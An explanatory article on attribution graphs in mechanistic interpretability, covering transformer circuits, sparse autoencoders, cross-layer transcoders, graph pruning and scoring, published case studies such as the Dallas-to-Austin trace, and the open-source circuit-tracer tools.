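# Attribution graphs in language models, from activation features to weight components

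## What it means to trace a computation through a language model

An attribution graph shows how a language model got from one prompt to one output. Its nodes are parts of the model's computation, and its edges measure how strongly each part affected later ones. Such graphs belong to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse engineer neural networks. Training sets the billions of numbers inside a language model, and even the developers can't tell from those numbers how the model arrives at an answer. Most attribution graphs since 2025 follow a method from the AI company Anthropic.

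Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024, answers "Austin". A person would take two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have memorized a similar sentence. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the computation and found both a two-step path through "Texas" features and a direct path from Dallas to Austin. A feature is a direction or unit learned from a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Each feature is active on few inputs and often has a describable meaning. The features in this study came from a transcoder, a wide, sparsely active network trained to imitate part of the model.

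An attribution graph has a node for each active feature at each position in the text. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) defines the size of an edge as the activation of the source times the weight that connects it to the target. With made-up numbers, a "Dallas" feature with activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature adds 2 to that feature's total input, which is the sum of all its incoming edges. A path is a chain of edges. One path goes from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", the researchers' label for features that promote the output "Austin", and another goes from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin". Researchers use their own judgment to name each feature after looking at the texts on which it is active, and they group similar features by hand.

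Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph on the model itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which "California" features became active. When they substituted these for the "Texas" features in the original prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". These results are good evidence that the Texas step matters for this answer, but weaker evidence for the method in general, since Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried and published the successes. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a graph also takes a few hours of human effort, even when the prompt has only tens of words.

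### The parts of a transformer

Claude is a transformer, as are most large language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 on which much interpretability research has relied, the list has 768 entries. Each layer then adds something to the vector at every token position, and the running total is the residual stream:

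$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

Here $a^{(i)}$ is the output of layer $i$'s attention heads and $m^{(i)}$ is the output of its MLP. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A gap of 3.56 between two logits therefore makes one token about 35 times as likely as the other.

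Tracing depends on the stream being a sum. Each layer starts by multiplying the stream by a matrix, so its input splits into separate contributions from everything earlier. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, multiply one layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights and call the product a virtual weight, which links the two layers directly however many lie between them. (This ignores normalization, a rescaling of the stream before each layer, which takes some extra care.)

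An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's width. The entries of the intermediate vector are the neurons. Textbooks often use ReLU as the nonlinear function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Only attention moves information between positions, so in the Dallas prompt some attention head must carry something from "Dallas" to the final "is". The heads in a layer run independently and add their outputs to the stream. Elhage and colleagues separate each head into a QK circuit, which decides where the head attends, and an OV circuit, which decides what it moves. For the QK circuit, write $x_i$ for the stream at the receiving position and $x_j$ for the stream at a position it might attend to. The head computes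 a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$, and their dot product is the attention score:

$$s_{ij} = q_i^\top k_j = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

Models usually divide the scores by a constant. A softmax over all positions $j$ up to $i$ then turns them into the attention pattern $A_{ij}$, a set of weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Many models also use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys according to their positions, so that the score depends on the distance between two tokens as well as on their content (*Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, 2025).

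The OV circuit is the matrix $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, and the head's output at position $i$ is

$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

If the attention pattern $A$ is held fixed, the head's output is linear, and each source token's share of it can be computed by multiplication. The pattern is harder to trace because each score depends on two positions, and the softmax makes each attention weight depend on the other scores too. Ameisen and colleagues treat the pattern as given, so their graphs show what moved from "Dallas" to "is" but not why the head attended to "Dallas".

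### Measuring what a part contributes

The obvious way to test whether a part of a model matters is to remove it and run the model again. Researchers call this ablation, and they have to choose what to put in the part's place. Suppose a head's output in some direction averages 5 over many prompts and is 6 on this one. Zero ablation removes all 6, although later layers may rely on the usual 5 as a kind of constant. Mean ablation replaces the 6 with 5, which removes only the 1 that was particular to this prompt. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses mean ablation, chosen after zero ablation gave noisy results. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the value from a different prompt, on the grounds that zeros and averages both put the model in states it would never reach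 by itself.

One also needs a number for how much the output changed. If only two answers are in play, the difference between their logits will do. For the whole distribution the usual measure is the KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t) \ln \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

which is zero when the original distribution $P$ and the altered one $Q$ agree. If the model gave two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the ablated model gives 0.5 to each, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37.

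Ablating $k$ parts one by one on $n$ prompts takes on the order of $nk$ runs, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes. A faster method estimates each part's effect from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an activation changes. An activation of 2 with a gradient of 0.5 has an estimated contribution of 1, which is exactly what zero ablation would remove if the output changed linearly with the activation. Attribution patching, which adapts this estimate to swapped-in values, needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, according to the review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). Because models are nonlinear, these estimates can be inaccurate. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimates for individual edges with the true effects of patching and found a weak correlation ($R^2 = 0.27$),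 with estimates about twice as large as the true effects. The edges in the Dallas graph are also gradient-times-activation products, but Ameisen and colleagues compute them in a rewritten model in which the direct effects between features are linear.

### Heads and neurons as nodes

Researchers traced circuits well before they could use learned features as the parts. A circuit is a subgraph of the model responsible for some behaviour, and the early ones were made of components that the architecture supplies, which were neurons in image models and mostly attention heads in language models. The best-known example is the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary", and the model gives the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one in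 99.3% of sentences of this type. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, replacing activations along one path at a time with activations from sentences about three unrelated names. They identified 26 heads in seven classes. Among them, duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before, S-inhibition heads use this to reduce later heads' attention to "John", and name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Backup name movers do little until someone ablates the regular name movers, and then they take over, so ablating a part can make it look less important than it is. The circuit also failed the hardest of the tests that Wang and colleagues set for it.

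All this took a lot of manual work, so Conmy and colleagues automated the search for edges with an algorithm called ACDC. It works backward from the output to the input, replacing the value on each edge with the value from a corrupted prompt and permanently deleting the edge if the KL divergence rises by less than a set threshold. On a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. It did badly in some other settings, and the results depended heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) treated the search as an optimization problem and scaled it to the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama, where 0.04% of the edges matched the full model's performance. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still uses ACDC rather than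 a gradient-based alternative, which recovered 2–15% of the accuracy of models above 160 million parameters, compared with 79–99% for ACDC at the same circuit size.

A small circuit can still be hard to interpret, because a head or a neuron may do several unrelated things. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and cautions that a head can appear to have a single role when it has more, and that inspecting heads one at a time misses behaviour spread over several of them (attention superposition). Neurons can also be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated inputs. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

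The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only roughly at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were rarely active, it kept all five, with their directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, and since cos 72° is about 0.31, a feature active at strength 1 also produces a reading of about 0.31 along its neighbour's direction. This interference does little harm if the two features seldom occur together, and a ReLU with a negative offset can filter out the false signal.

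Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive inputs, each of which calls for a different next token. The lowest achievable loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82) if the neuron fires for one input and ln 2 (about 0.69) if it fires for two, so ordinary training would favour the polysemantic neuron.

If features are directions spread across neurons, a second network can try to recover them. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector $x$ as

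$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i(x)$, the output of a matrix followed by a ReLU, is how active that feature is. Training minimizes the squared error of the reconstruction plus an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the feature activations, which drives most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples from a layer of 512 neurons and obtained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. The size is the researcher's choice, and so is the strength of the penalty.

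*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) disputes that circuits need learned features. It argues that earlier comparisons should have measured the MLP's neurons rather than its output after the second matrix. On subject-verb agreement in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, switching to the neurons made circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better gradient method, some 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly, and the advantage of sparse autoencoders disappeared. Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment in the instruction-tuned version of the model. Their trace returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, and these fell into the same kinds of groups as Anthropic's features. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name capitals of other states. These results show that neuron circuits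 can be small and causally effective. They are weaker evidence that the circuits are easy to read, because the researchers picked the 23 neurons by hand, and the paper acknowledges that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Activations or weights

Neurons and learned features are both results of computation. An active "Texas" feature indicates that information about Texas is present at some point in the model, but not which weights put it there. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, see this as a serious limitation of methods that fit simpler functions to a model's activations. Those functions have a different form from the network's own, so it is hard to connect them to the parameters that perform the computation, edit those parameters with predictable results, or say how the model will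 behave on text unlike the text under study. They instead split the weight matrices into pieces and use those pieces as nodes.

Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices. A rank-one matrix is the outer product $u v^\top$ of two vectors. Applied to an input $x$, it gives $u\,(v^\top x)$, which is the vector $u$ scaled by the dot product of $v$ and $x$. With $u = (1, 2)$ and $v = (3, 0)$, the matrix has rows (3, 0) and (6, 0). The input (1, 5) gives $v^\top x = 3$ and an output of (3, 6), and the 5 has no effect because the second entry of $v$ is zero. A matrix can be split into rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways, and most of them would be useless for explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues look for a split in which the model needs only a few pieces, called subcomponents, on any given input. A node in the resulting graph is part of the trained model whether or not a prompt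 uses it, while a "Texas" node in the Dallas graph represents something the model computed on that one prompt.

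## Building an attribution graph from transcoder features

Ameisen and colleagues developed the procedure behind the Dallas graph on a small 18-layer research model, which they call 18L, and then applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first train a transcoder to imitate the model's MLPs. For each prompt, they rewrite the model in terms of the transcoder's features, compute how strongly each active feature drives the later ones, and prune the resulting graph until a person can read it.

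### Transcoders within and across layers

Sparse autoencoder features are awkward nodes for an attribution graph. If one autoencoder covers an MLP's input and another covers its output, the effect of a feature in the first on a feature in the second passes through the MLP's nonlinearity, so its size depends on what else is active. A transcoder instead predicts the MLP's output from its input. This puts the nonlinearity inside the features, so the links between features can be linear.

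A per-layer transcoder (PLT) does this for a single layer. Ameisen and colleagues prefer a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^{\ell}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the activations of the features in that layer are

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

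Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}$ is the direction that one feature reads. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. With a threshold of 1, an input of 3 stays 3 and an input of 0.8 becomes 0. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output $y^{\ell}$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

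so features from every layer up to $\ell$ contribute to it. A feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to. The CLT for 18L has 17 layers, because the model's first layer has no MLP, and a feature in layer 3 therefore has 15 decoder vectors.

Training fits all layers together and minimizes the sum of two losses. One is the reconstruction error, and the other is a penalty on activity:

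$$L_{\mathrm{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\right\|^2, \qquad L_{\mathrm{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of features per layer, $W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell}$ concatenates all the decoder vectors of feature $i$, and the researcher chooses $\lambda$ and $c$. The L1 penalty in an ordinary sparse autoencoder keeps growing with the activation, whereas tanh levels off at 1. Since tanh 2 is 0.96 and tanh 4 is 0.999, doubling the activation of an already strongly active feature barely raises the penalty, so the penalty approximates a count of the active features. Multiplying by the size of the decoder prevents the network from lowering the penalty by halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector, which would leave its output unchanged.

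The largest CLT for 18L has 10 million features across all layers and was trained on about 3 billion tokens. The largest for Haiku has 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens. The average number of features active per token, called L0, is 88 for 18L and 235 for Haiku. The normalized reconstruction error is about 11.5% for 18L and 21.7% for Haiku, so the larger model's CLT leaves more unexplained even with three times as many features. Academic groups can afford to train smaller CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, an open-weight Google model, would take roughly 210 hours to train on one H100 GPU. One with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours.

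For the same number of features, a CLT has about as many encoder parameters as a set of PLTs but roughly $L/2$ times as many decoder parameters. The benefit is a graph with shorter paths. The residual stream of many models grows from layer to layer, and since each layer normalizes its input, a signal of constant size has less and less influence. These models therefore amplify some information repeatedly, and a PLT graph shows each amplification as a separate feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph has a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapses into features in layer 1. For an example of this kind, the average path from the prompt to the output was 2.3 steps long with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. The shorter path is easier to read, but it hides steps that the original model may take. With equal training compute, Ameisen and colleagues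 found CLTs better than PLTs on some measures and about equal on others.

### Rewriting the model for one prompt

A trained CLT can replace the MLPs while attention and the rest of the model run as usual. At each MLP's input, this replacement model computes the features that read at that layer. It then replaces the MLP's output with the sum of what these features and those from earlier layers write there. With the largest CLT, the replacement model for 18L agreed with the original about the most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues made the test harder by excluding trivial cases, choosing only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Still, a model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining any particular answer. Its errors also build up, because once an early layer's output is slightly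 wrong, later features receive inputs unlike any in the CLT's training data.

To get around this, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, normalization denominators and MLP outputs. Then they replace the MLPs with the CLT, fix the attention patterns and denominators at their recorded values, and add an error term at every layer and token position. The error term is the true MLP output minus the CLT's output. If the MLP produced (2, 1) and the CLT produced (1.5, 1.2), the error term is (0.5, −0.2).

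Every activation and logit in the local replacement model now matches the original model exactly. The match would hold even for a badly trained CLT, because larger error terms would make up the difference, so it is not evidence that the features do what the MLPs did. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but may differ from it elsewhere. Measuring how much the replacement model differs from the original requires experiments that perturb both.

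Fixing the attention patterns and denominators makes the effect of one feature on another linear. Suppose a source feature has activation $a$ and decoder vector $d$, so that it adds $a\,d$ to the stream at its position. An attention head with a recorded weight of 0.5 carries this to a later position, the next layer's normalization divides by a recorded 2, and a target feature there reads the direction $u$. The source then adds

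$$a \times \frac{0.5}{2}\; u^\top W_{OV}\, d$$

to the target's input, and doubling $a$ doubles the contribution. In the original model, doubling $a$ could also change the attention weight from 0.5 to something else and make the denominator larger than 2. In the rewritten model, the only nonlinearity left is the JumpReLU inside each feature, so it is the target's input before the JumpReLU (its preactivation) that depends linearly on earlier features.

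### Nodes, edges and sums

The graph has four kinds of nodes. Embedding nodes stand for the tokens of the prompt, feature nodes for the CLT features active at each position, error nodes for the error terms, and output nodes for candidate next tokens. By default, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source implementation of the method, includes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if a smaller number covers 95% of the probability. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. A trace has to stop at an error node because the graph has no information about where the error came from.

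Let $s$ be a source feature at layer $\ell_s$ and position $c_s$, and $t$ a target feature at layer $\ell_t$ and position $c_t$. The edge between them is the source's activation times a virtual weight:

$$e_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\mathrm{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{\!\top} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell\,\to\, c_t,\ell_t}\; W_{\mathrm{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

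The sum runs over the layers at which the source writes before the target reads. $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ is a Jacobian, a matrix that relates small changes in the stream at the source's position to changes at the target's position. The triangle indicates that the calculation treats MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization denominators as constants, an operation called a stop-gradient. The Jacobian is then a sum over all routes through residual connections and attention heads. A residual step leaves the vector unchanged, and a step through a head multiplies it by the attention weight and the head's OV matrix. If the "Dallas" feature from the earlier example reads at layer 2 and the "Texas" feature at layer 4, the weight of 0.5 between them might consist of 0.3 from what "Dallas" writes at layer 2 and 0.2 from what it writes at layer 3.

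A single backward pass from the target's input computes all of its incoming edges without listing the routes one at a time. The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of targets, and also with the length of the prompt, since each extra token adds more active features. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues work backward from the output, tracing the most influential features first and stopping at a set number.

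Because all the links are linear, a feature's preactivation $h_t$ is the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_{s \in S_t} e_{s\to t}$$

where $S_t$ contains the nodes in earlier layers at the same or earlier positions. If edges of 2, 1.5 and −0.5 arrive at a feature, its preactivation is 3, and if its threshold is below 3, its activation is 3 as well. Attribution is often an estimate, but here it is a complete account of the feature's input within the rewritten model.

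This sum also limits what a feature can compute in one step. Suppose a feature reads two numbers from an addition problem, with one contribution from each. Its preactivations for 1+4 and 2+3 must add up to the same total as those for 1+3 and 2+4, because both pairs of problems contain the same four contributions. If the first two exceed the threshold, at least one of the others must too. So no feature can respond to all pairs that sum to 5, and to nothing else, directly from the two numbers. An intermediate step is necessary, and Ameisen and colleagues found one in Haiku on the prompt "calc: 36+59=". Some features act like entries in a lookup table, including a group that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and drives features for sums ending in 5. A parallel path tracks the approximate size of the sum, and together the two paths produce 95. When the researchers suppressed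 the features for a first number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, which has the last digit of 9+9. Suppressing the features for a second number ending in 9 gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92. The tens digit was right both times, so the paths do seem to be separate, but the exact wrong answers are harder to explain.

One part of each edge, the virtual weight, is the same for every prompt. If attention plays no role, this weight is the dot product of the target's encoder vector with the sum of the source's decoder vectors at the layers in between. Interference makes virtual weights unreliable as a wiring diagram for the whole model. Millions of features share one residual stream, so two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. Ameisen and colleagues sampled weights around 1,000 features and checked them on about 150 million tokens. A significant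 share of even the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together. Multiplying each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together makes the strongest connections easier to interpret. But this sometimes turns extremely small weights into large ones, so the result depends heavily on how often features are active together and less on the original weights. A graph for a single prompt avoids most of the interference by leaving out every feature that is inactive on that prompt.

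### Deciding which nodes to keep

The full graph for even one prompt is too big to inspect, because about a hundred features are active at each token and a short prompt can have millions of edges. To choose which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues measure how much each one influences the output over all paths, including indirect ones.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the Dallas graph had only four nodes: the embedding of "Dallas", a "Texas" feature, a "football" feature and the output "Austin". The "Texas" feature receives 2 from "Dallas". The "football" feature receives 3 from "Dallas" and 1 from "Texas". The output receives 3 from "Dallas", 6 from "Texas" and −1 from "football". Summing the inputs to each node gives preactivations of 2 for "Texas" and 4 for "football", and a logit of 8 for "Austin".

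To measure influence, take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total arriving at the same target. The "Austin" inputs of 3, 6 and −1 become 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. With one row per target and one column per source, in the order Dallas, Texas, football, Austin, the normalized matrix is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0.75 & 0.25 & 0 & 0\\ 0.3 & 0.6 & 0.1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

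(This $A$ has nothing to do with the attention pattern.) $A$ holds the strengths of paths with one step, $A^2$ those of paths with two steps, and so on, where the strength of a path is the product of its edges. Adding them all up gives the indirect influence matrix:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 1 & 0.25 & 0 & 0\\ 1 & 0.625 & 0.1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

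The last row contains each node's influence on "Austin". "Texas" has an influence of 0.6 through its direct edge and another 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 through "football". "Dallas" has an influence of 1 because every path in this small graph leads back to it. When a graph has several output tokens, Ameisen and colleagues average their rows, weighting each by the token's probability.

The algorithm then sorts the nodes by influence and keeps them from the top down as long as their cumulative share of the total does not exceed a chosen threshold. "Dallas" makes up 58% of the total of 1.725, and "Dallas" and "Texas" together make up 94%. At a threshold of 0.95, the algorithm keeps both, along with the output, and drops "football". (The default threshold of 0.8 is meant for graphs with far more nodes, and would remove "Texas" from this one.) Because the algorithm takes absolute values, "football" would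 get the same score if it raised the "Austin" logit by 1 instead of lowering it.

A second round removes edges. Each edge's score is its normalized strength times the influence of its target, and the algorithm keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98% of the total score. With the default settings, the two rounds together reduce the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500.

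### How much of the computation a graph covers

Ameisen and colleagues score a graph by how much of its influence comes from error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's inputs that comes from features and embeddings instead of errors, averaged with more weight on nodes that have more influence on the output. The replacement score is stricter: it is the share of influence that can be traced from the output back to the prompt without ending at an error node. For a pruned graph, the removed nodes count as errors.

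In the small Dallas graph, the replacement and completeness scores are both 1 before pruning because there are no error nodes. Pruning "football" leaves a tenth of the input to "Austin" unexplained. The prompt still accounts for 0.3 of that input directly and 0.6 through "Texas", so the replacement score is 0.9. The completeness score is a weighted average of the fraction of each node's input that is explained. "Austin" has 90% explained and a weight of 1, and "Texas" has 100% explained and a weight of 0.6, so the score is (0.9 + 0.6) / 1.6, or about 0.94.

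On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which 18L completes with "telephone", the graphs from transcoders with 10 million features had these scores:

| Nodes from | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The PLT graph explains almost as much of each node's input, but much less of that input traces back to the prompt. Longer paths could account for most of this gap. If 80% of the influence avoids an error at each step, 64% remains after two steps and only 41% after four. This comparison of the two graphs uses one prompt. Over a set of 260 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues also found that switching from PLTs to CLTs raised the scores more than any other change they tried. Adding features also produced large gains, but these diminished as more were added.

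They also tried using the MLP's own neurons as nodes, setting all neurons below some activation level to zero. Both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than the neurons at reconstruction and interpretability. However, an activation threshold is a fairly crude way to select neurons, and Arora and colleagues got much more favourable results for neurons a year later when they chose them using gradients.

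Pruning lowers the scores further. On the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which 18L completes with "SG", the graph shrank as follows:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the pruning threshold from 0.95 to 0.8 removes 181 nodes and lowers completeness by 0.17. The 55 remaining nodes are few enough to inspect one by one, but about 30% of their weighted input comes from errors or pruned nodes. Many other graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges after pruning. The diagrams in published case studies are smaller because the researchers select the parts they find interesting. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not score these diagrams, because they often omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features indicating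 that the prompt is a maths problem.

### Completing an acronym

The main worked example in Ameisen and colleagues is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which 18L completes with "DAG". The group is fictional, so the model can't have memorized its acronym and has to work out the remaining letters from the words.

The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word drive features at the end of the prompt that promote the word's first letter in the correct place in the acronym. "Analytics", for example, drives a "say _A" feature, where the underscore stands for another letter. This feature and the ones for D lead to "say DA_". Together with the path from "Group", they lead to "say DAG" features and then to the output. Attention heads carry the information from each word to the last position, where MLP features amplify it.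 Each group of word features also has a direct edge to the output that passes only through attention heads.

Other features activate inside an acronym, or on an N at the start of one. They help the model produce an acronym and account for the letter already there. "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, although its initial is the N already in the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the heads attend, an effect the graph leaves out.

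Getting from the pruned graph to this account takes much interpretation. Features in early layers often respond to particular tokens and features in late layers often promote particular tokens, so these are easy to name. Features in the middle layers are more abstract. Several features may also have the same role. For example, three features respond to "Digital", each in a different case or context. Only the word's first letter matters here, and all three features have positive edges to the same later features, so Ameisen and colleagues merge them into a supernode, which they treat as one unit. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method that worked for every case.

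To check the account, they multiplied the activations of one supernode at a time by −1 in the original model, keeping the attention patterns fixed. Suppressing a word weakened the features for its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_". With attention fixed, an intervention is almost certain to confirm a direct edge, because the edge describes the same linear path. Effects further along, such as those on the output, are better evidence for the account. Multiplying "say _A" by −1 barely changed the output, and the effect became visible only at −5, partly because this supernode contains a single feature, while "say D_" contains six.

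The researchers also varied how many layers the intervention covered. In the graph, "Analytics" acts mostly through the "say" features, which are in layer 13 and later. An intervention that extends past those layers should therefore lose some of its effect, because it holds the MLP outputs in its range at values computed in advance, and the "say" features there can't pass the change on. This prediction is more specific than predicting that suppressing "Analytics" will hurt "DAG", because it depends on where in the model the later steps take place.

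### Open-source tools

Outside researchers can run the procedure on open-weight models, but not on 18L or Haiku, because Anthropic has not released their weights. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), participants in the company's fellowship programme built a public library for this, called circuit-tracer, and Decode Research, which runs the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, added a web interface. The library builds and prunes graphs, displays them for labelling, and lets users change a feature's value and see how the output changes. It does not train transcoders, so users need an existing set for their model.

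Hanna and colleagues used it to repeat the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 2B with a CLT of 2.5 million features, and again found "Texas" features between "Dallas" and "Austin". They multiplied the activations of the "Texas" features by −4 and set "California" features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, to 10 times their original value. The most likely answer changed from "Austin" (probability 0.44) to "Sacramento" (0.30). The two-step path is more credible because it also appeared in a different company's model, through a different transcoder. But the interventions had to be very strong, so the result is weak evidence of how much the features contribute at their normal strength. In another test, they suppressed the features for Spanish after "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"), and the model continued in English.

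The range of models has grown since then. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page for version 0.5.0 lists these transcoders:

| Model | Sizes | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B | PLT and CLT |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | PLT and CLT |
| Qwen 3 | 0.6B to 14B | PLT |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | PLT |
| GPT-OSS | 20B | CLT |

Most of the larger models have only PLTs. If the results from 18L carry over, their graphs probably have longer paths and lower replacement scores. The two CLTs for Gemma 2 2B have 426,000 and 2.5 million features, compared with 30 million for Haiku.

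Decode Research's *Releases* page records the changes to the library. Support for CLTs was added in August 2025. A version from January 2026 can load models through NNsight, a library that works with most open language models. Earlier versions could only load models that someone had reimplemented in a particular format. Since February 2026, users have been able to trace back from any chosen token or direction, such as the difference between two logits. This helps users investigate why a model preferred one answer to another, as in the indirect object experiments. Version 0.5.0, from April 2026, added transcoders that keep a fixed number of features active at each token, including a set for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

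Some transcoders have a skip connection, a linear path from input to output alongside the features. Until January 2026, the library left this path out when it computed error nodes, which made the error nodes and their edges too large. Graphs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 from before the fix therefore look less complete than they should if they used such transcoders.

Neuronpedia lets users generate graphs in a browser without writing code. Hanna and colleagues describe support for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B, and Neuronpedia added Gemma 3 in January 2026. Users can also upload graphs made with other libraries. Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced a new kind of graph for Qwen 3 1.7B in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (April 2026). OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, developed this kind of graph, which has learned nodes for attention as well as transcoder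 features.

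## Where transcoder graphs depart from the model they describe

An attribution graph can contain steps that the original model never takes, because error terms guarantee that the local replacement model matches the original on its prompt even if their internal steps differ. Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how closely a replacement model follows the original's internal steps.

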